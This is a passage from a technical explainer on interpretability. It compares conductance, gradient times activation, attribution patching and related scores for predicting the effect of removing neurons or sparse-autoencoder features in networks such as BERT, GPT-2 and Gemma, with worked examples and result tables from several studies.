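Gradient times activation exactly predicts the effect of removing either neuron alone but not the effect of removing both, while conductance is right only for the pair. Conductance therefore does badly on a test that removes one neuron at a time, which uses only the first two rows, and gradient times activation does badly on a test that removes the whole layer, which uses only the last row. Neither test shows which score is better, because the two scores serve different purposes. An engineer who plans to suppress one neuron wants to know how that will change the output, so the first two rows are the right test. Those rows can't be used to divide the credit for the output among the neurons, because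 they count the same output twice.

Many people who score neurons want to know what would happen if they removed one. Gradient times activation predicts this with a correlation of 0.92 after a single backward pass, which is useful to them, so calling the result an artefact goes too far. But the result can't show that gradient times activation is the better measure of contribution in general.

Even when neurons are removed one at a time, gradient times activation is not always the better predictor. In the saturated function min(y, 1) discussed earlier, removing y lowers the output by 1, as conductance predicts, but gradient times activation predicts no change. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change in y, which can be very different from the effect of setting y to zero.

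Gradient times activation therefore predicts the effect of removal less accurately when the output responds nonlinearly to a single neuron, while conductance is less accurate when neurons interact, because it divides their joint effect among them. The higher correlation for gradient times activation suggests that interactions, together with the mismatch between zero and the baseline activation, reduced accuracy more than saturation did in Dhamdhere and colleagues' networks. This could differ in other networks.

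The effects of removing neurons one at a time can mislead someone who wants to remove several. In the earlier function F = min(h1 + h2, 1), where either neuron alone is enough to produce the full output, gradient times activation correctly predicts that removing one changes nothing. An engineer who removed both on this evidence would lose the whole output. Each neuron's conductance of 1/2 overstates the effect of removing that neuron alone but indicates that the pair matters. The sentiment network, where many filters contribute to the output for each text, may contain such groups.

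The value that replaces a neuron's activation matters too. Dhamdhere and colleagues used zero, as did Lundstrom and colleagues, while Shrikumar and colleagues used the activation at the reference input. *FlyHack* (2026) measures the effect of replacing each connection's value with zero, with an average over other data, and with the value from a contrasting input, in a vision model whose wiring follows that of real neurons. It compares these effects with IG and a one-step method that multiplies a gradient by a change.

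The scores ranked the most important connections highly regardless of which replacement they were based on. But their sizes matched the sizes of the effects well only when both used the same replacement, and using the same one helped the one-step method most. *FlyHack* treats the three replacements as distinct causal questions. On that view, the fair test for conductance resets neurons to their activations at the baseline, as in the digit experiment, and the fair test for gradient times activation sets them to zero.

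### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies include conductance, and Arora and colleagues noted that benchmarks of gradient-based attribution have left it out. Some work does use it for other purposes. *Model Fusion via Retrofitting* (2025), for example, describes a way of merging neural networks in which conductance or DeepLIFT scores can give more weight to important neurons, but this use does not test how well the scores predict the effect of removing neurons.

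Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a theoretical link between conductance and removal. They consider outputs that are sums of separate branches, such as min(h1, 1) + h2. A score has what they call additive order preservation if ranking the branches by the score's absolute value matches ranking them by the absolute change in output when one branch is reset to its baseline activations. Conductance has this property because, by completeness, a branch's conductance equals the change in that branch's term.

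They prove that the average gradient times the change in activation, the score behind EAP-IG, lacks this property. In an example constructed for this text, F = h² + k, with h = x² and k = 0.9x, and x goes from 0 to 1. Resetting h to 0 lowers F by 1, and resetting k to 0 lowers it by 0.9. Conductance also gives h a score of 1 and k a score of 0.9, but the average gradient times the change gives them 2/3 and 0.9, which ranks k first.

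The theorem covers only sums. When neurons' activations are multiplied together, as in the example network, conductance can rank two neurons differently even though removing either one has the same effect. Wu and colleagues reply that the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is a sum of branches, so the simple case is still informative about the general one. But a first-order expansion leaves out the interactions that cause the problem.

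Their experiments used language models and scored the connections between components instead of single neurons. They selected the highest-scoring connections for a task, using either conductance or the average gradient times the change, and repeated the selection on four different samples of 1,000 texts. The connections selected by conductance overlapped from sample to sample as much as those selected by the other score, or more. When they kept only the selected connections active and held the rest at their values for a contrasting input, the two selections reproduced the full model's behaviour about equally well.

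## Both ideas applied to language models

Wu and colleagues scored connections in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer gives each word of a text an embedding and updates these embeddings layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Skip connections bypass both, so each head or block only adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The final total determines a score for every possible next word. The target output is usually the log-probability of the right answer or the difference between two words' scores.

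### Patching, and a fast estimate of it

In activation patching, a common experiment on these components, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and records how the target output changes. If the prompts are "The film was very good" and "The film was not good", a component whose copied activation changes the model's output from negative to positive is probably involved in processing "not".

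The experiment takes one forward pass per component. The version of BERT that Dai and colleagues studied has 36,864 neurons, so one pair of prompts requires 36,864 passes. If the prompts have ten words and the researcher patches each position separately, it requires ten times as many.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described a faster estimate called attribution patching:

change in F ≈ (h_source − h) · ∂F/∂h

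Here h is the activation in the run that the researcher alters, and h_source is the activation copied in from the other run. The researcher computes the gradient in the run to be altered, before making any change. If a component outputs a vector, as an attention head does, the method sums the products over the vector's entries. It needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, however many components the model has.

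This is the variant of gradient times activation that subtracts a reference activation. The sign is reversed because it estimates the change in the output instead of how much the output falls. Suppose the negation neuron has an activation of 2 on "not good" and 0.5 on "very good", and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the "negative" score. The estimate is (0.5 − 2) · 1.5 = −2.25. If h_source were 0 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be −3, which is gradient times activation with a minus sign.

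The estimates depend on which run the researcher alters. In the example network, copying either neuron's baseline activation into the run on (1, 1) gives an estimate of −1. Copying either neuron's activation from (1, 1) into the baseline run gives 0, because both gradients are zero at the baseline. All four estimates are exact, because changing either neuron in the run on (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0, and neither neuron alone can raise it from 0 in the baseline run.

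### Where the estimate goes wrong

The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the gradient, but several parts of a transformer are highly nonlinear. An attention head scores each position's relevance by comparing a query vector from the position that receives information with a key vector from the position that might supply it. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head copies a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, into the receiving position.

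When one position gets nearly all the weight, the softmax is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has a weight of 0.998 because its score is higher by 6. Patching in a key that makes the scores equal lowers that weight to 0.5, a fall of about 0.50. But the slope at the original score is only 0.0025, so multiplying it by the change in score gives an estimated fall of 6 · 0.0025 = 0.015. If the patch instead raises the difference from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the estimated rise is 1.5, which is three times the real change and more than the maximum possible change of 1.

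Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) warn in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* that attribution patching can produce false negatives. The first of these two cases is a false negative, because the key matters a great deal but its score is close to zero. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, a refinement for saturated attention. A direct fix is to recompute the softmax with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for what comes after it. The change in the attention weights is then exact, and recomputing one softmax takes far less computation than rerunning the whole model.

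Normalisation layers cause errors in the gradient estimate when the edit is large compared with the rest of the residual stream. For example, if the stream has just two numbers, 10 and 1, a layer that divides both by the vector's length turns the second into 0.0995. Setting the 10 to zero raises that output to 1, an increase of 0.90. The gradient estimate of the increase is 0.099, about nine times too small.

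Such lopsided activations are common in language models, where a few positions in the text often have huge values, known as massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that in the middle layers of ten language models, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations.

Effects that cancel can also cause errors. Suppose a component adds h to the output directly, and a later block subtracts max(h − 1, 0). At h = 3, the direct route has a slope of 1 and the route through the block has a slope of −1, so the total gradient and the estimate are both zero. But removing the component lowers the output from 1 to 0. The combined function is min(h, 1), the saturated function from earlier sections, here split between a skip connection and a later block. Scoring the two routes separately would show that the component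 affects the output through both.

Signed scores can also cancel when researchers average them over many prompts. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this problem in pruning by taking absolute values.

Attribution patching can fail completely for some target outputs. Some experiments use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an edit moves the model's whole distribution over next words. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when there is no edit. Its gradient there is zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

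The first term that isn't zero is the second-order one. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, writes it as

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀGδ

where δ is the edit to the activations and G is a matrix that measures how strongly the output distribution responds to each direction. In 99 tests on 11 models, the measured divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. The edits were small, so the test doesn't show how well the formula predicts the effect of removing a component entirely. Picozzi also reports that using G to correct for the geometry of the output improves feature attribution.

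### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Syed and colleagues' edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which replaces the single gradient with an average of gradients taken along a path from one prompt's input embeddings to the other's.

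Averaging the gradient along the line helps with both saturation and the KL divergence. In the attention example, suppose the difference between the two scores grows at a steady rate from 0 to 6. The average slope is then 0.083, and multiplying it by 6 gives the correct value, 0.50. For the KL divergence, the gradient is zero only at the unedited end of the line, so the average isn't zero.

EAP-IG still differs from conductance because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change, while conductance multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point. Suppose the two attention scores stay equal for the first half of the line and the difference grows to 6 only in the second half. Conductance is still 0.50, the real change in the weight. EAP-IG now gives 1.00, because its average includes the steep slope from the first half, when the difference wasn't changing. Layers below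 a head can easily produce such uneven changes, although EAP-IG and conductance performed about equally well in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Scoring the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that each of these directions, called a feature, represents one recognisable concept.

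A feature's activation z is the amount of its direction d in the sum. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is the layer's gradient multiplied by d, number by number, and added up. Gradient times activation for a feature is therefore

z · (d · ∂F/∂h)

One backward pass gives ∂F/∂h for the layer, and computing each feature's attribution then takes only a short multiplication. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used attribution patching on features to find and edit circuits, groups of features that together produce a behaviour. Integrated Gradients (IG) also works, usually along a straight line from all features at zero to their actual activations. This is Layer Integrated Gradients with the features as the layer.

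The sum of the features never reproduces the activations exactly, so it leaves a remainder. Researchers can keep this remainder in place when they remove a feature, but it then acts like a skip connection, and its share of the credit isn't assigned to any feature. They can instead run the model on the reconstructed activations alone, but the scores then describe a slightly degraded model.

### Predicted and actual effects of removing a feature

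In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well the product predicts the effect of removing single features. They used four language models, each with an autoencoder on one layer, and tasks such as naming a country's capital, giving a person's occupation and subtracting two-digit numbers. For each task, they picked features whose activations were statistically related to the model's performance. They then set one feature at a time to zero at every position except the first, leaving the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. They compared the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the estimate from a single backward pass.

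The table shows how often the estimate had the right sign, counting only cases where the removal had any effect. It also shows the correlation between estimated and actual changes. Both figures are averages over tasks.

| Model | Feature removals tested | Right sign | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92.0% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 90.5% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 92.6% | 0.57 |
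| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97.5% | 0.97 |

The estimate predicts the direction of the effect reliably in all four models, but it predicts the size well only in GPT-2 and Llama. In the Gemma models, a few large errors could have lowered the correlation sharply while leaving most of the signs correct. Only 23 feature-task pairs qualified for the main analysis of Llama, so its results are based on few features.

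In one example, the estimation error grew when several features were removed at once. Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing one feature raised the probability to 0.403. In the study's standardised units, the estimated change was 0.224 and the real change was 0.201, an overestimate of 11%. For ten features removed together, the estimates summed to 0.479 and the real change was 0.381, an overestimate of 26%. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

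The same prompt also shows that a large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. Removing another feature changed the layer's activations four times as much, measured by the length of the change, but moved the probability only from 0.349 to 0.353. The gradient in that direction was close to zero, so the estimate correctly predicted almost no effect.

Guo and colleagues also tried to predict the effects of the removals from correlations alone. They fitted a line relating the strength of a feature's direction at the last position to the log-probability of the answer, and used its slope. The predicted sign was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This comparison is harsh, because many features never fire at the last position. For those features the line predicts no change, which was counted as wrong.

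Multiplying activation by gradient on each prompt and then averaging can give a different result from averaging each one first and then multiplying. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one prompt, where the gradient is 1, and 0 on another, where the gradient is −1. The average of the products is 2, but the product of the averages is 2 · 0 = 0. The difference is the covariance of activation and gradient, which can be large for features that fire rarely. It exceeded the product of the averages in 17% to 52% of the cases tested, depending on the model, and reversed the sign in 4% to 26%. Storing only average activations and average gradients saves space but loses this covariance.

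The estimate also becomes less accurate as the edit grows. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction at the last position. The estimate was nearly perfect for very small steps, as it must be if the derivative is correct. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the features. At five times that step size, the share rose to 65% to 74%.

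The rankings also got worse as the steps grew. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the estimate identified the feature with the largest response all 28 times at small steps, 16 times at a step of one maximum activation, and 5 times at a step of five maximum activations. Random choice would have been right about 3 times. An engineer who plans to steer strongly should therefore measure the effect at the intended strength.

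### Rankings that change with the autoencoder

A feature's score can be accurate even if the feature itself is a product of chance in the autoencoder's training. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the training data. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set a feature to zero, and by other measures including gradient times activation and IG. They then checked how many of the top 50 features had a close match in another autoencoder.

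The table gives the percentage of the top 50 with a match for five of the nine models compared. The number after the slash is for autoencoders trained on activations with the dominant direction removed.

| Model | Setting to zero | Gradient times activation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 / 73.0 | 12.5 / 83.5 | 7.0 / 82.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 94.0 | 0.0 / 96.0 |
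| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 / 94.5 | 17.0 / 93.0 | 11.0 / 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 / 94.5 | 16.0 / 46.5 | 31.0 / 88.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 / 93.5 | 45.5 / 63.0 | 34.0 / 86.5 |

In GPT-2 and Qwen, about 47% of all autoencoder features recurred across training runs, but the features that seemed most important almost never did. The cause is the dominant direction that massive activations create. An autoencoder can represent this direction with one feature that points the same way, or with several that point partly elsewhere and whose errors cancel, and different training runs produce different combinations.

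A small example based on Delisle and Tan's proof shows why such features look important. Suppose the activation is 10 units in one direction, and two features, tilted 60 degrees to opposite sides of it, reproduce it with activations of 10 each. Removing one feature leaves 5 units in the original direction and 8.7 units sideways, a direction in which the model never had any activation. Removing both leaves nothing sideways. Removing one feature has a large effect mostly because the two features' sideways parts no longer cancel.

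Using a different score from this report would not fix that. Gradient times activation, IG and conductance all give exactly the effect of removing the single feature, including the sideways part, if the layers above are linear. Delisle and Tan instead either remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, or leave features that point even slightly along it out of the ranking. The second remedy needs no retraining. It excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features and raised the matches to between 77.5% and 96% when they ranked features by setting them to zero.

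In the Gemma models, by contrast, ranking by actual removal was already stable, while both gradient-based rankings were not. With the dominant direction taken out, IG's top 50 recurred more often than those of gradient times activation in eight of the nine models, and the gap in Gemma-2-9B was large. This favours IG only for stability, since the comparison doesn't show how far the rankings agree with one another. The measures also combine effects across words differently. The two gradient-based scores add up absolute values over all words, so a feature that helps on some words and harms on others ranks high, while the effects of actually removing it partly cancel.

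For IG, Delisle and Tan doubled the number of steps until the scores added up to within 1% of the change in prediction error and the top 50 had nearly stopped changing. Thirteen of the 92 runs had not met both conditions at the limit of 128 steps, which affects the figures before the slash for Qwen and Gemma-2-9B.

### Conductance in a search engine's language model

Conductance itself has been used less on transformers. Vast and colleagues applied total conductance to MonoBERT, a model that search engines use to re-rank results. It reads a query and a passage together and labels the pair "relevant" or "non-relevant". They wanted to find neurons responsible for each label.

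They first had to choose a baseline. They tried several on 1,000 examples and measured how much more probable the "relevant" label was than the other one. The difference was 1 with the original text, 0.67 with all embeddings replaced by zeros, and 0.21 with every word replaced by the padding token, which is normally used as filler. Replacing only the query did not change the difference in either case. They chose full padding. The usual all-zero embedding would have been a poor baseline here because the model still rated it as fairly relevant.

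They computed conductance with 100 steps on eight collections of queries and passages, from web search to biomedicine and news, using only pairs that the model labelled correctly. A neuron here is one output of any linear transformation in the model, including the queries, keys and values of the attention heads. They summed each neuron's conductance over all the words, then averaged the sums over examples.

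To test the scores, they set the highest-ranked neurons to zero and had the modified model re-rank passages. The table shows the percentage drop in ranking quality on MS MARCO (the web-search collection on which the model was trained) and the average drop over five collections from LoTTE, a benchmark with other topics. Ranking quality is measured by nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results and gives more weight to higher places. The top 0.1% is about 200 neurons.

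| Neurons set to zero | MS MARCO, top 0.1% | MS MARCO, top 1% | LoTTE, top 0.1% | LoTTE, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for "non-relevant" on MS MARCO | 42.9 | 52.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Highest for "relevant" on MS MARCO | 4.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| In the top group for "non-relevant" on every collection that has that label | 2.4 | 12.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| In the top group for "relevant" on every collection | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
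| Random, in the same layers | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The first row is strong evidence that conductance finds neurons the model depends on. Removing about 200 of them did great damage, including on topics outside the training data, while removing random neurons did none. Like the pruning tests on ResNet-152, this experiment did not compare conductance with a simpler score, so gradient times activation might have found the same neurons with one backward pass per example.

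The evidence for a core set of relevance neurons is weaker. Vast and colleagues found neurons that ranked high for "relevant" on all eight collections, but removing them had little effect. This may be partly because requiring a high rank on every collection leaves fewer neurons to remove.

They also found that almost no neuron ranked high for both labels and concluded that separate sets of neurons handle them. But with only two labels, anything that makes one more probable makes the other less probable by the same amount. A neuron that consistently raises the probability of one label therefore can't rank high for both, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence about how the model works.

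A further claim is that some neurons are used only for unfamiliar topics. One argument is that the seven collections outside the training data shared more top neurons than all eight collections did. But adding a collection can never increase the number of neurons common to all of them. Comparing the collections in pairs is a fairer test, and it showed a clear difference only after two collections were left out.

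For the "non-relevant" label, the highest-ranked neurons clustered in the last two layers, with a smaller group in layers 7 to 12. Most of the neurons in this smaller group were in the attention values and outputs, and none were in the queries or keys. With an all-zero baseline, the group in the middle layers grew and the group in the last two layers shrank, but the conclusions stayed the same.

### Following influence through the layers of BERT

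A list of neurons doesn't show how they work together. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) traces a word's influence along routes that pass through one node per layer. Each node is a word's whole embedding at that layer. For a chosen route, the method multiplies the derivatives from each node to the next, then averages the product along the line from a baseline to the input. With a single node between the word and the output, the result is conductance without the factor for how far the word's embedding is from its baseline.

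A ten-word sentence has at least a million such routes through a six-layer BERT, so the method searches one layer at a time. It picks the first-layer node that keeps the most influence, holds it fixed, picks the best node in the next layer, and continues to the output. It then refines each step by choosing either one attention head or the skip connection.

Most of the tasks tested grammar. In a sentence such as "The farmer that the parents love ___ tall", the model has to score "is" higher than "are", and the target output is the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong one. The baseline replaces each word with the mask token, BERT's symbol for a missing word.

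Lu and colleagues tested the routes by keeping only the nodes on them and setting all others to zero. For comparison, they kept the same number of nodes chosen by conductance, by internal influence or at random. The table gives the accuracy on five of the seven tasks.

| Nodes kept | Verb, relative clause | Verb, prepositional phrase | Pronoun, number | Pronoun, gender | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
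| On the traced routes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Highest internal influence in each layer | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All (the whole model) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Conductance did far better than internal influence, which was often no better than chance. Conductance still did worse than the traced routes, which makes sense because the best node in one layer and the best node in the next may lie on different routes.

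The reduced models beat the whole one on the pronoun tasks, but the target output already contains the correct answer. Lu and colleagues kept only the routes of words that pushed towards that answer, which removed much of what had pushed the model towards wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT works better without most of its nodes. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between conductance and internal influence, since both used the same target output.

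Skip connections made up 75.4% of the head and skip nodes on the traced routes. When Lu and colleagues replaced each of these skip connections with all the attention heads that run parallel to it, accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing. A layer's conductances add up only if nothing bypasses the layer, and this condition matters in practice because scoring only this model's attention heads would miss most of the influence.

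The routes also differ in the negation example. In "not good", the word "not" pushed towards a negative verdict without interacting with "good". In "not bad", "not" again pushed towards negative, which was the wrong direction, but "bad" interacted with it in a middle layer and pushed strongly towards positive. Lu and colleagues suggest that BERT treats "not" as a negative word by default and as a negation only before a negative adjective. They base this on two sentences, so it remains a guess.

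### Recent uses of conductance

Conductance has also been used in medical research. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. They scored the last-layer activations of the best model, ModernBERT, with six methods, including total conductance, gradient times activation and Layer Integrated Gradients. They also scored the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

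They use six methods because different methods often disagree, which undermines doctors' trust. They combine the six sets of scores into a weighted average and train another network to produce explanations close to it. They judge the result by how few features it highlights and how little it changes when the input changes slightly. A wrong explanation can do well on both criteria, so these criteria don't replace a test that removes the highlighted neurons. Conductance and gradient times activation also have the least room to differ at the last layer, because so little of the network lies above it.
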